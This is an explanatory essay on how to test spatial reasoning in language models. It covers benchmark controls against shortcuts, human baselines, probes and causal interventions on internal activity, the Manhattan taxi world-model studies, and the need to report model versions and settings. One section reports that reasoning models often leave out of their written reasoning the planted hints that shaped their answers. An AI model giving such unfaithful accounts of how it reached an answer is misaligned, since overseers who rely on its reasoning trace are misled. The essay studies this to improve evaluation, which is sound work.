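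A program can easily generate new spatial questions by placing objects at random coordinates and calculating the answers. This prevents a model from passing by memorising particular items, but the model can still learn the template, as the training on VSI-Bench's templates shows. A designer should therefore also vary how the questions are built.

A stricter control is to change one word of the description so that the correct answer flips. In the room with the door, the lamp and the sofa, the sofa was on the left of someone facing the lamp. Changing "north" to "south" in the sofa's position relative to the lamp would put it on the right. A designer can ask both versions and give credit only when a model gets both right. A model that ignores the changed word gives the same answer twice, so it gets half the questions right but none of the pairs. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the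 pairs.

Suhas and colleagues applied a similar idea to photographs. They inserted an object into one photograph of a pair and asked models whether the two were still consistent. The pair becomes contradictory only if the other photograph should show the spot where the object was added. A model that only notices the new object can't tell whether the pair is consistent. The twelve models scored between 47.0% and 55.7%, where guessing would give 50%, and two of them answered "yes" every time.

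### One problem in several forms

A model that relies on the wording of a problem should do worse when only the wording changes. *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea in a benchmark called MentalMap, which describes 100 simulated homes in English, Mandarin, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, German, Arabic and Thai. Native speakers checked the translations. A ninth version presents the same information as structured text, to separate spatial reasoning from skill in a particular language. The tasks include recalling where an object is, adopting another viewpoint, tracking changes, and writing out the home's contents as a graph.

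GPT-4o's results show why the ninth version is useful. On questions about tracking changes, it scored 29.8% in Arabic, 52.4% in English and 61.5% with structured text, so much of its trouble in Arabic seems to come from the language. On questions about viewpoint, it scored 36.0%, 32.4% and 34.2%, in the same order. Language and format made little difference to these scores, so the wording is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

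In the same comparison, the small model Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English on a yes-or-no question about rotation, but between 0% and 3% in most other languages. Random guessing would score about 50% in any language. The model may have favoured one answer in English and the other elsewhere, or replied in a form that the scoring software didn't accept. Either way, the 90% is not good evidence that it understood rotation.

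Low scores on MentalMap also need careful interpretation. Pan and colleagues gave a sample of the questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. The speakers averaged about 41% on keeping track of changes and scored 0% on viewpoint in every language, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. The sample was small, but these results suggest that a model's failure on the viewpoint questions is weak evidence that it falls short of people.

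Jiang and colleagues varied the source of the text instead of the language. For one part of SpatialText, people described 100 photographs of rooms, with the ambiguities and shifts of perspective of ordinary speech. For the other, a program generated 80 scenes from coordinates, which determine the answers exactly. Half of the generated scenes leave out information on purpose, so the correct response to some questions about them is that the answer cannot be determined. The two parts have complementary weaknesses. Models can exploit typical room layouts to answer questions about the natural descriptions, and the generated descriptions can be so tidy that success on them may not carry over to ordinary language.

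But the two halves ask different kinds of questions, so a difference in score between them doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, whereas MentalMap's translations do. Most of the models were also small. The much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 correctly answered 86% of the questions about changing perspective in the human-written half, so the finding that models rely on word associations may not apply to it.

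### Same Space or Not

Cao and colleagues combined several of these controls in *Same Space or Not*. Each of its 1,000 questions shows four pictures of a virtual room, taken from different positions. Three show the same room. For the fourth, the researchers altered the room by swapping two objects, moving one, rotating one, mirroring the layout, deleting an object, or changing a detail such as an object's colour. The model has to pick the picture of the altered room and explain its choice. With only two pictures, it could detect a contradiction but could not tell which picture was wrong.

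In one question, pictures B and D show a basketball, and pictures A and C don't. The place where the ball should be is out of view in C, so C is consistent with B and D. That place is visible in A but empty, so A is the altered picture. A model that only looks for missing objects can't choose between A and C.

Every question uses the same text, so the text contains no clues to the answer. Cao and colleagues chose the questions from more than 10,000 candidates, and each had to pass three human checks. One reviewer, who knew the answer, confirmed that the evidence was visible in the altered picture and in at least two others. Another, who had not seen the question before, answered it from the pictures alone and then looked for alternative answers. Finally, reviewers tried shortcuts, such as listing the objects in each picture or comparing nearly aligned pictures pixel by pixel, and discarded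 any question they could solve that way.

They also tested one shortcut by having seventeen image-recognition models choose the picture that looked least like the other three. The models scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, which is worse than guessing.

The human score of 83.3% comes from ten adults who had not helped to design the test and who answered 100 questions each. The 39.7% belongs to GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models. The results varied enormously with the kind of edit:

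| Edit | Questions | People (%) | Astra Pro (%) | Astra Pro with a valid explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | 101 | 97.0 | 92.1 | 85.1 |
| Detail | 101 | 97.0 | 83.2 | 78.2 |
| Mirror | 101 | 95.0 | 64.4 | 56.4 |
| Delete | 101 | 98.0 | 61.4 | 57.4 |
| Move | 250 | 71.6 | 27.2 | 20.4 |
| Rotate | 346 | 76.0 | 7.2 | 5.2 |
| All | 1,000 | 83.3 | 39.7 | 34.9 |

The overall scores depend heavily on the mix of questions. Moves and rotations, the edits Astra Pro handles worst, make up about 60% of the test. If all six edits counted equally, Astra Pro would score about 56% and people about 89%. People would still be well ahead, but the result might be described differently.

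The last column counts an answer only if the explanation also points to real and sufficient evidence in the pictures. An AI panel screened the explanations, and a human reviewer judged every one that accompanied a correct choice. Across the six models, 404 of the 1,368 correct choices failed this standard, some because the model had invented a change and others because the explanation was too vague. The stricter score gives less credit for lucky guesses, although an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. The human participants chose a picture without giving an explanation, so the 34.9% has no human counterpart, and comparing it with 83.3% overstates the measured gap.

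### Why 7.23% is worse than not knowing

Random guessing would get about 86 of the 346 rotation questions right. Astra Pro got 25, or 7.23%, and the other five models did about as badly. Luck can't plausibly explain a shortfall this large, so the models must be biased toward the wrong pictures.

A simple calculation shows roughly how strong this preference is. Suppose an unaltered picture misleads the model on a share d of the questions, and the model guesses evenly among all four answers on the rest. Its score would be (1 − d) × 25%, so a score of 7.23% implies that d is about 71%. The real process is surely messier, but occasional confusion would not produce such a low score.

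The likely cause is that an unaltered object can look very different from a new angle. In a development study of 100 questions, Cao and colleagues compared versions with and without distractors, which are unaltered pictures that look as if something has changed. The models' mistakes were spread fairly evenly over the unaltered pictures when there was no distractor, but when there was one, its share of the mistakes was more than 30 percentage points higher than that of either other unaltered picture. The models seem to treat differences caused by the camera angle as changes to the room.

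A much weaker model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 23.9% on 67 of the rotation questions, which is close to chance. Astra Pro may have done worse because it detects differences that the smaller model misses but attributes them to the wrong picture. After training on 700 of the other questions with explanations, the smaller model reached 58.2% on the same 67, so the task is at least partly learnable. Cao and colleagues used different rooms in the training and test questions, but the model may also have learned something about how the software makes its edits.

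Questions about moved objects seem to be hard for a partly different reason, which is that much of the difficulty seems to be in working out where the cameras were. On a set of 100 questions, Astra Pro scored 40% when it received advice on how to compare the pictures, and 61% when it also received the exact camera positions. On the questions about moved objects, its score rose from 20% to 70%. Supplying the positions is a bit like supplying a calculator in the coordinate case, except that locating a camera from its picture is itself a spatial problem by most definitions.

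### Distractors built from models' mistakes

Cao and colleagues used the mistakes five models made in the development study to guide how they designed the distractors. An enthusiast could fairly object that any system will look bad on a test built around its weaknesses. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found some support for this in language tests. Datasets that people had built to fool a particular model were harder for models in general, but they lowered that model's scores the most.

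Astra Pro was not one of the five, because Cao and colleagues tested it on the development questions only later. The distractors therefore weren't tailored to it, although they may still exploit weaknesses it shares with the others. Its lead over the runner-up, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, which scored 24.2%, is more doubtful, because GPT-5.6 Sol Pro was one of the five and the test may be harder for it than for Astra Pro.

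The size of the gap between models and people is doubtful too, because nobody designed distractors around people's mistakes. When Cao and colleagues replaced the distractor with a clear frontal view in the development questions, Astra Pro got every swap and deletion right, and its score on moves rose from below 30% to above 60%. The final scores therefore don't estimate how often models and people would make mistakes in ordinary rooms.

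The questions are still valid with the distractors, because each has one right answer and visible evidence for it, and people usually answered correctly. Anyone with an accurate layout of the room could do so, however misleading the other pictures were. Cao and colleagues also fixed the 1,000 questions before the main tests and removed none afterwards, so they didn't keep only the ones that models failed.

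How much the objection matters depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that a model keeps a coherent record of a scene across viewpoints, questions designed to expose an incoherent record are reasonable. To test whether a model does as well as people in everyday scenes, researchers should sample those scenes without selecting for the models' known weaknesses.

### Shortcuts that nobody has named

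Controls can only exclude shortcuts somebody has thought of. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their human checks targeted particular shortcuts and may have missed others. Brown and colleagues make a similar point about their method. A stronger model might find patterns theirs missed, and a test that leaves out the images can't detect clues to the answer within them.

Fodor thinks shortcuts can't be fully eliminated from tests. He describes an experiment in which BERT, an early language model, learned to solve logic problems almost perfectly. When the researchers drew new problems from the same range by a slightly different procedure, BERT's score on the harder ones fell close to chance, because it had learned statistical quirks of the first sample. Fodor argues that any sample of problems from a sufficiently complex task will contain such quirks, and that nobody can find and remove them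 all.

This seems right, and it applies to spatial tests as much as to logic. He also concludes that language models lack robust reasoning, but this is less well supported because much of his evidence comes from GPT-4 and older models. He suggests that newer models may succeed through complex but superficial heuristics. That suggestion cannot be falsified unless someone specifies where those heuristics would fail.

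Critics can avoid this by saying which questions another suspected shortcut would get wrong, or by writing a program that uses the shortcut and reporting the program's score, as Cao and colleagues did with the seventeen image-recognition models. If the program does about as well as the language model, the test needs repair. If it does much worse, that shortcut alone can't explain the model's score, and the criterion can list it among the explanations a pass would rule out.

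## Using a model's stated reasoning and internal activity as evidence

Controls on the questions limit how a model could have reached its answers, but researchers can also test this more directly. In order from weakest to strongest evidence, they can read the model's reasoning trace, have the model draw the layout, try to read the layout from its internal activity, and change that activity to see whether the answer changes.

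### Written reasoning

*SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) checked the reasoning traces of nine vision-language models on 899 questions about photographs. People had already recorded each photograph's objects and their arrangement in a scene graph. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each trace with the scene graph and gave it a faithfulness score from 0 to 1. The score covers the whole trace, and the paper leaves checking each step for future work. A correct answer counts as a shortcut if its trace scored 0.5 or less.

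By this measure, four of the nine models answered at least 79% of the questions correctly but had shortcut rates of 39% to 58%. The table compares them with GPT-5.4, the least accurate model.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Shortcut rate (%) | With a cutoff of 0.4 (%) | With GPT-5.6 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-4B | 81.3 | 58.0 | 29.6 | 69.9 |
| GLM-4.1-9B | 81.3 | 45.3 | 0.3 | 59.5 |
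| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.9 | 39.0 | 0.9 | 54.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 79.3 | 47.3 | 14.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.2 | 24.6 | 0.0 | 37.3 |

The rates depend heavily on the cutoff. The judge's instructions reserve 0.5 for reasoning that is "mostly grounded" but has weak or missing support in some step, and nearly all of the "shortcuts" by GLM and Claude scored above 0.4. Some of these traces only restate the question as an answer, which is no evidence of reasoning. Others may be brief because the prompt asked for "concise reasoning". The second judge ranked the models similarly but was much stricter. When two people scored the same traces, their faithfulness scores had a correlation of only 0.44, and the main judge did about as well (0.49).

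In one photograph, some bread lies to the right of a knife, and the question is whether any kittens are further to the right. The photograph contains no kittens, so a model can answer "no" without reasoning about where anything is. Claude reasoned soundly that there were birds to the right of the bread and no kittens anywhere, and it never mentioned the knife.

Even a trace that gets every relation right may not show how the model produced its answer. Sousa and colleagues measure whether a trace is faithful to the scene, whereas *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) uses "faithful" for a trace that correctly describes the computation behind the answer. This requires, among other things, that the steps helped cause the answer and that the trace omits nothing critical. A model could guess that the cup is on the table and then write a flawless derivation from the description. The explanations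 that Cao and colleagues scored in *Same Space or Not* have the same limitation.

Researchers have tested whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer. They plant a hint in a question and, when the model follows it, check whether the stated reasoning mentions using the hint. According to a study cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models mentioned it less than 20% of the time.

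*Beyond Semantics* (2025) describes a more extreme case. Researchers trained models on mazes, correct paths and traces of a search algorithm, but for some models they swapped the traces between mazes. A model trained on swapped traces still found a correct path in 98.0% of test mazes, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained on the right traces scored 100%. On mazes generated in another way, the model trained on swapped traces scored 76.6% and the other scored 99.3%, so the content of the traces seemed to help with generalisation. These models were trained for one task, and their results don't show that traces never affect a model's answers. GPT-5 did much worse on McCarty and Morales's imagery puzzles when it reasoned less, which suggests that its reasoning helped it solve them.

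A better test is to change the trace. Suppose a model has written that the door is at (0, 0), the lamp at (2, 0) and the sofa at (2, 3). A researcher moves the lamp to (−2, 0) and the sofa to (−2, 3) in the trace and has the model continue from there. If the model relies on the written coordinates, it should now place the sofa on the right of someone in the doorway who faces the lamp. If it still answers "left", it may not have used the trace, or it may have detected the error and used the description instead. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) calls a trace necessary if changing it changes the answer, and distinguishes this from a trace that merely contains enough information to determine the answer.

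When researchers can't edit the trace, they can change the question. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes a test in which researchers change whatever part of the question the trace presented as decisive. This is similar to changing one word so that the answer flips, but the trace determines what to change. The test shows whether the trace predicts the model's behaviour, but not that the model needed to write the trace.

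### Drawn layouts

A drawn map is easier to check than prose, and it commits the model to more spatial relations. A prose trace may cover only the two objects in the question, but a map of eight objects fixes the relations between all 28 pairs.

In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) generated descriptions of two to eight objects, each with a correct map made from ordinary keyboard characters. A program can compare a model's map with the description. Every model they tested described maps better than it drew them. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 72.5% at describing and 53.6% at drawing.

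Training the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,000 examples of turning descriptions into maps raised its drawing accuracy from 29.2% to 67.9%. Its accuracy at answering questions from the descriptions alone, without drawing anything, also rose from 75.0% to 82.2%. A copy trained only to describe maps fell slightly to 73.7% on those questions.

Huang and colleagues also tried three older benchmarks that involve no maps. StepGame requires combining a chain of directions, bAbI task 19 is about finding a route, and SpartQA asks complex spatial questions in natural language.

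| Training | StepGame (%) | bAbI task 19 (%) | SpartQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| Drawing maps | 64.8 | 34.8 | 69.8 |
| Describing maps | 48.8 | 28.5 | 70.7 |
| Both | 63.3 | 38.4 | 75.5 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that learning to draw maps gives a model spatial understanding that generalises. The StepGame results support this best, because learning to draw maps improved the model's performance while learning to describe them made it worse. The large improvement on SpartQA is weaker evidence, since learning to describe maps helped just as much. The untrained model may have struggled with the wording or answer format as well as the geometry.

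A bad map doesn't show that a model failed to work out the layout, because placing characters on a grid is a separate skill. OpenAI's small open model GPT-OSS-20B answered 93.3% of the questions correctly from the descriptions, but its maps were only 44.0% accurate. Drawing a map first can even lower a model's score. Before training, Qwen scored 75.0% from the description alone, 66.6% when it drew a map first, and 83.7% when it received a correct map along with the description.

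Checking whether the map and the answer agree is more informative. When the untrained Qwen answered first and then drew, the two agreed in 46.1% of cases, and 88.5% of the answers in those cases were correct, compared with 71.1% overall. After training on drawing, the two agreed in 73.2% of cases, and 97.5% of those answers were correct. Agreement doesn't show that the model used the map, because it was about as common when the answer came first as when the map did. Huang and colleagues think that the map and the answer probably reflect the same underlying representation. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether such a representation exists.

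### How probes and causal interventions work

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are the model's internal activity. A probe is a small predictor trained to read some quantity from them. To find out whether a model records the lamp's position in the room with the door and the sofa, researchers could proceed as follows:

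1. Write a few thousand descriptions that put the lamp at different distances east or west of the door. Its coordinate x is positive in the east and negative in the west.
2. Run the model on each description and save the numbers from one layer.
3. Using most of the descriptions, find the weighted sum of those numbers that comes closest to x. This is the probe.
4. Test the probe on the remaining descriptions.

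Researchers usually report the result as R², which is 1 minus the probe's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

A layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 numbers per token, but suppose there were only two, a and b, and the best probe was x = a − b. If the activity for a room is a = 5 and b = 3, the probe gives x = 2, which places the lamp two metres east of the door.

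This shows that the position can be read from the activity, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, the researchers make a causal intervention: they change the activity to a = 3 and b = 5, so that the probe gives x = −2, and let the model continue. The text still puts the lamp in the east. If the model relies on this activity for position, it should now answer that the lamp is to the west, and that someone in the doorway facing the lamp has the sofa on their right. Its answer about the lamp's colour should stay the same. As a control, the researchers can make an equally large change that leaves x unchanged, such as a = 7 and b = 5. If this also changes the answers about position, the first change may have altered them only by disrupting the model.

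A criterion that uses probes should also require running the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that a probe can score highly on a network that has learned nothing. A network with random settings still turns its input into many different numbers. With enough of these numbers, some weighted sum of them will come close to almost any smoothly varying quantity. In the paper's simulation, about 100 numbers were enough for a probe to recover positions almost perfectly.

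Kutluozen and colleagues propose three stricter checks, which they applied to vision models. Two of them test whether the quantity accounts for most of the variation in the activity. That seems too strict for a language model, which also has to keep track of grammar and everything else in the text. The third check, which is more useful for a criterion, is to train the probe under one condition and test it under another, such as a different visual style. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) reports this kind of transfer in language models. Probes trained on controlled descriptions of spatial layouts also worked on more natural sentences in four languages, and changing the activity along the directions they found changed the models' predictions.

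### Probing small language models

An and colleagues used probes and interventions on small open models in English, Chinese and Arabic, with a family of tasks for each of their three primitives. For relational composition, the probe had to recover one object's position relative to another. For transformation, it had to recover which way someone faced after a series of turns. For state updating, it had to recover a point's coordinates after a series of moves, rotations and similar operations. The table gives the English results for two models, with the best layer for each probe.

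| Task family | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accuracy (%) | Probe R² | Llama-3-8B-Instruct accuracy (%) | Probe R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational composition | 49.0 | 0.37 | 4.0 | 0.38 |
| Transformation | 28.0 | about 0 | 2.0 | about 0 |
| State updating | 62.0 | 0.40 | 2.0 | 0.39 |

The highest R² in any language was 0.46, for state updating in Chinese. These scores suggest a rough record of position and no readable record of direction. The probes could only find information in the form of a weighted sum, so Qwen might record direction in another form. But its accuracy on those questions was close to the 25% expected from guessing, which gives little reason to think it does.

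Llama's results show the risk of relying on probes alone. Its probes did about as well as Qwen's, but Llama answered almost no questions correctly. Its scores were far below chance, which suggests that it mostly failed to reply with one of the four letters. Llama may have had the information but been unable to give it in the required form, or it may never have used it, and the probe scores are compatible with both.

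An and colleagues then ran Qwen on two versions of a state-updating problem that differed in one operation, such as "move left" and "move right", and copied the activity of a middle layer from one run into the other. This shifted the answers towards those for the version the activity came from, most strongly in layers 14 to 18, which shows that these layers carry information that affects the answer. This evidence is less specific than the lamp example, because copying a whole layer's activity transfers everything that differs between the two runs, not only the position.

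They also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Removing the most important spatial features reduced accuracy by 14.5% on state updating and 29% on transformation, while removing non-spatial ones made almost no difference. The second figure is hard to interpret. Accuracy on transformation was only 26% to 28%, so the 29% must be a relative reduction, which would take the model to about 20%, below chance. Losing spatial information shouldn't push accuracy below chance, so the removal may have disturbed how the model chose among the answer letters.

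They describe the models' spatial representations as transient because the probe scores peaked in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones. This drop doesn't seem like much of a weakness, since the last layers only have to produce the letter of the answer, and a model no longer needs the coordinates once it has computed that answer. Their finding that the three task families shared only 12% to 18% of their spatial features is better evidence against a single general-purpose map.

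The models had 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and had to answer with a single token, without writing any reasoning. The study therefore provides little evidence about much larger models that can write out coordinates and refer back to them.

### The taxi model

The best-known evidence against maps in language models is in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, by Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024). They trained models from scratch on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, each with a start, a destination and a series of turns. The models' top-ranked turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe recovered the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

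Vafa and colleagues argued that a high rate of legal moves is not enough to show that a model has a coherent map. In a version of Connect Four where each column holds 1,000 discs and play continues until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random makes legal moves more than 99% of the time without using any information about the board. Vafa and colleagues tested longer sequences instead. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, a model with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The model trained on random walks through the city did so in only about half of the cases, and models trained on shortest routes did much worse.

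Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes and found streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. One model trained on shortest routes produced valid routes 99% of the time without detours, but only 66% of the time when 1% of its turns were replaced by the legal turn it ranked lowest, and 6% when 10% were replaced.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues followed this up in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) with what they call an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, the probe uses only the model's outputs. Researchers give a model a small amount of new data that depends on the true state of a system and see how it extrapolates. A model trained on planetary orbits predicted them accurately, but when researchers trained it further to predict forces, its predictions did not resemble Newton's law of gravity. Models trained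 on the board game Othello tended to treat positions with the same legal next moves alike. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* adds that models recovered the simplest systems, but this ability faded quickly as the systems became more complex.

The taxi result looks different now that *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) has examined the random-walk model's internal activity. The paper could identify 99.6% of the intersections from that activity with at least 90% accuracy. A probe given the activity and a legal move could also identify the next intersection 89.2% of the time.

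They then tested whether the model used this information. They stopped the taxi one move from its destination and edited the model's internal activity to replace the taxi's current intersection with another that was also one move away, but in a different direction. In 93.0% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so in only 8.0% of cases when the edit used random intersections.

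The model seems to have had a good map but lost track of its position on it. This happened mostly when a long ride was still far from its destination, a situation that was rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct intersection, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

This corrects the diagnosis for one model, but it doesn't overturn the 2024 study, because the model was still unreliable. In the models trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections, so those models seem to lack a good map. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast in a separate experiment, where training on exploratory walks produced map-like representations and training on shortest paths produced narrower rules of thumb.

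The kind of map matters too. The edits show that the random-walk model used a record of which intersection the taxi was at and which moves were possible there. Latitude and longitude could also be read from the model's activity, with an R² of 0.988, but Beckmann and colleagues didn't show that the model used them. Changing the signal for the destination's direction made the taxi follow the new direction, so the model did use that signal.

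### Whether to require internal evidence

Some people would judge language models by their behaviour alone, just as we accept that a taxi driver knows the city without scanning her brain. One practical reason, given by Vafa and colleagues (2025), is that the mechanisms of large models are hard to understand and may not reflect how a model behaves on new data. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) gives this some support. It tested explanations of models' behaviour by changing the input and checking whether the behaviour changed as the explanation implied, and found that interpretability tools did not improve the explanations. One of the models was Qwen3-8B, so better tools or larger models might give a different result.

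The case for requiring internal evidence is that behaviour can be misleading about whether a model has a map. A model can choose legal turns without one, and the random-walk model had one even though its routes suggested otherwise. Answers alone also can't identify the format of a representation, as Anderson argued. He made an exception for physiological data, and edits like those to the taxi model are much like that data.

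Whether internal evidence is needed seems to depend on the claim. If the claim is that a model solves certain spatial tasks, internal evidence is irrelevant, and a model that fails the tasks shouldn't pass because of a high probe score. If the claim is that the model has a general method, internal evidence can support it, but well-controlled questions can provide most of the evidence. If the claim is that the model holds a map, the criterion should require internal evidence, including a causal intervention with a control edit.

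A failed probe shouldn't refute that last claim by itself, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong layer or for the wrong format. A much stronger refutation would be an intervention that reliably changes a recorded position without changing any answers that should depend on it, though the model might also store the position elsewhere. The criterion should also specify how researchers will choose the layer, because trying every layer and reporting the best one gives a probe many chances to succeed by luck.

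### Models that outsiders cannot inspect

Outsiders can't intervene on a closed model in this way because they can't record or edit its internal activity. Results from an open model are a poor substitute, since even taxi models trained on the same city differed greatly in whether they had a usable map.

Outsiders can still change a relation that the trace relied on, ask for a map and check whether it agrees with the answers, or test whether two descriptions of the same situation lead to the same conclusions. Vafa and colleagues ran the last test on GPT-4 in 2024. It solved every seating puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further clues after one set than after the other. If a developer publishes only a summary of the reasoning trace, outsiders can test whether the summary predicts the model's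 behaviour, but they can't judge the trace itself.

Passing these tests would be good evidence that a closed model has a general and fairly coherent method, but it wouldn't establish that the model holds a map internally. Under a criterion that requires internal evidence, the verdict on that claim should be "undecided" until the developer runs the intervention or lets somebody else run it. A sceptic then can't count the missing evidence as a failure, and a developer who wants to claim more than good performance has a reason to provide access.

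## Specifying which model is tested and under what conditions

Taken literally, the claim "language models cannot reason spatially" covers every language model under every condition, so one capable model would refute it and no amount of testing could confirm it. In practice, people say it after testing a few models with particular settings, and other choices could have led them to the opposite conclusion. On a Snorkel AI benchmark about a two-dimensional grid world, GPT-4.1 scored 14.55%, o3 scored 76.67% and GPT-5.4 scored 99%.

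Even when a study tests many models, its average score can misdescribe individual ones. *SpaceAct* (2026) tested ten models on interactive 3D tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of them, GPT-6 Astra 84.1% and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, while the other seven averaged 25.6%. The average for all ten is about 42%, well below the score of any of the top three.

A criterion should therefore fix seven settings:

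| Setting | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version |
| Date | When the tests ran |
| Input format | Text, images or video, and the form the answer must take |
| Reasoning effort | The effort setting and any limit on the length of the output |
| Tools | Whether the model could run code, edit images or search the web, and through what software |
| Prompt | The full wording, including any hints |
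| Attempts | How many the model gets, how they count, and how many moves each one allows |

The date matters even when the version is exact, because readers need to know which better models existed at the time.

### A verdict from 2024

Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues (2025) asked *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* and answered "Not yet". Frontier models are the most capable ones available. Their benchmark, SPACE, has 15 tasks adapted from research on human and animal cognition. In five, the model sees a walkthrough of an environment, then has to estimate directions or distances, pick out the correct map, retrace the route or find a shortcut. The other ten are on a smaller scale and include rotating shapes, completing mazes and remembering a sequence of taps.

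All but one of the tasks also have a text version, in which arrays of characters replace the pictures. The table shows GPT-4o's results on six multiple-choice tasks, where random guessing would give 25% accuracy.

| Task | GPT-4o, images (%) | GPT-4o, text (%) | People, images (%) | People, text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating direction | 32.0 | 28.7 | 82.8 | 66.7 |
| Choosing the right map | 33.3 | 46.7 | 96.6 | 66.7 |
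| Mental rotation | 33.3 | 41.9 | 78.5 | 90.0 |
| Perspective-taking | 26.5 | 55.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Remembering taps | 68.0 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding targets among distractors | 70.2 | 98.8 | 95.0 | 96.0 |

With images, GPT-4o was close to chance on the first four tasks. It did much better on the text version of the perspective-taking task, which closely matches the image version. The mental rotation scores are harder to compare because the text version uses only flat shapes and a few rotations. People did worse at choosing maps in text than with images, probably because long series of character arrays are hard to read. A human baseline should therefore use the same format as the model's test.

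In 2024, "not yet" was a fair summary of the benchmark's navigation tasks, but not of all its tasks. The newest models in the paper, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are more than two years old. Evidence about later models comes mainly from other tests, and it is mixed. GPT-4o reached the goal in only 10.4% of SPACE's pictured mazes. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) found that GPT-5.5 solved 96 of 100 pictured mazes. In *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025), GPT-5 had the highest average across eight spatial benchmarks, but perspective-taking was still the most widespread difficulty. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 50.0% on a task where the best earlier result was 36.25% and people score about 79%. "Not yet" is no longer a safe answer for mazes, but these tests differ from SPACE,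 so they can't replace a rerun of it.

### How far behind the tested models are

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how often papers test outdated models. They searched a database for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated named language models on applied tasks. For each paper, they compared the most capable model tested with the most capable one available at the time. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and gives GPT-5 a score of 150.

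The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third larger than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year. Most papers didn't say when the tests ran, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The typical gap is therefore quite uncertain, but by either figure researchers tend to test weaker models than they could.

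They also estimate that 52.5% of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on. Spatial reasoning was not among the five fields they chose, so the rates for spatial papers may differ. They stress that they don't know whether newer models would have changed any particular result. An old model's failure may still apply to its successors, but researchers have to test those successors to find out.

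### Input format and prompt

The same model can pass a test with one type of input and fail it with another. In an experiment from *Theory of Space* (2026), a model explored an environment, researchers secretly moved some of the objects, and the model had to explore again and update its map. Stanford AI Lab reports that GPT-5.2 identified orientation correctly 97.9% of the time in the text version and 14.3% in the visual one.

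In Rodríguez Salgado's maze tests, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31 of 100 mazes from pictures, but 90 when it received the same mazes as correct text grids. Most of its trouble with the pictures was evidently in reading them. Reporting only the first score could have led readers to think that the model was bad at planning routes.

Spatial problems can be hard even when they are presented as text. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (2026) tested models using written descriptions, and the best model scored 59.46%, compared with 74.42% for people.

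The answer format also affects results. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (2026) compared giving a whole path at once with choosing one move at a time. Choosing one move at a time helped weaker models by up to 5.4%, because they made fewer formatting errors, but hurt stronger ones by up to 5.6%, because it interfered with planning ahead. A researcher who used only one format would misjudge how much the models differ.

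Prompts can also change a score, but they don't reliably control a model's method. Rodríguez Salgado told models not to convert the maze into a grid and to trace the path visually, as a person would. GPT-5.4 solved 17 of 20 mazes with this prompt and 19 with the standard one, a difference that could easily be luck. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out a grid anyway. If a criterion requires a particular method, researchers have to check that the model used it.

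### Reasoning effort

Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 solved 15 of the 100 pictured mazes, and eight of those were nearly empty grids with a straight path. It solved 92 at low effort and 96 at medium effort. Depending on the setting tested, the results could support either "GPT-5.5 can't solve mazes" or "GPT-5.5 solves almost any maze of this size." The tests by An and colleagues that allowed only one token per answer likewise measured what models can do without written reasoning.

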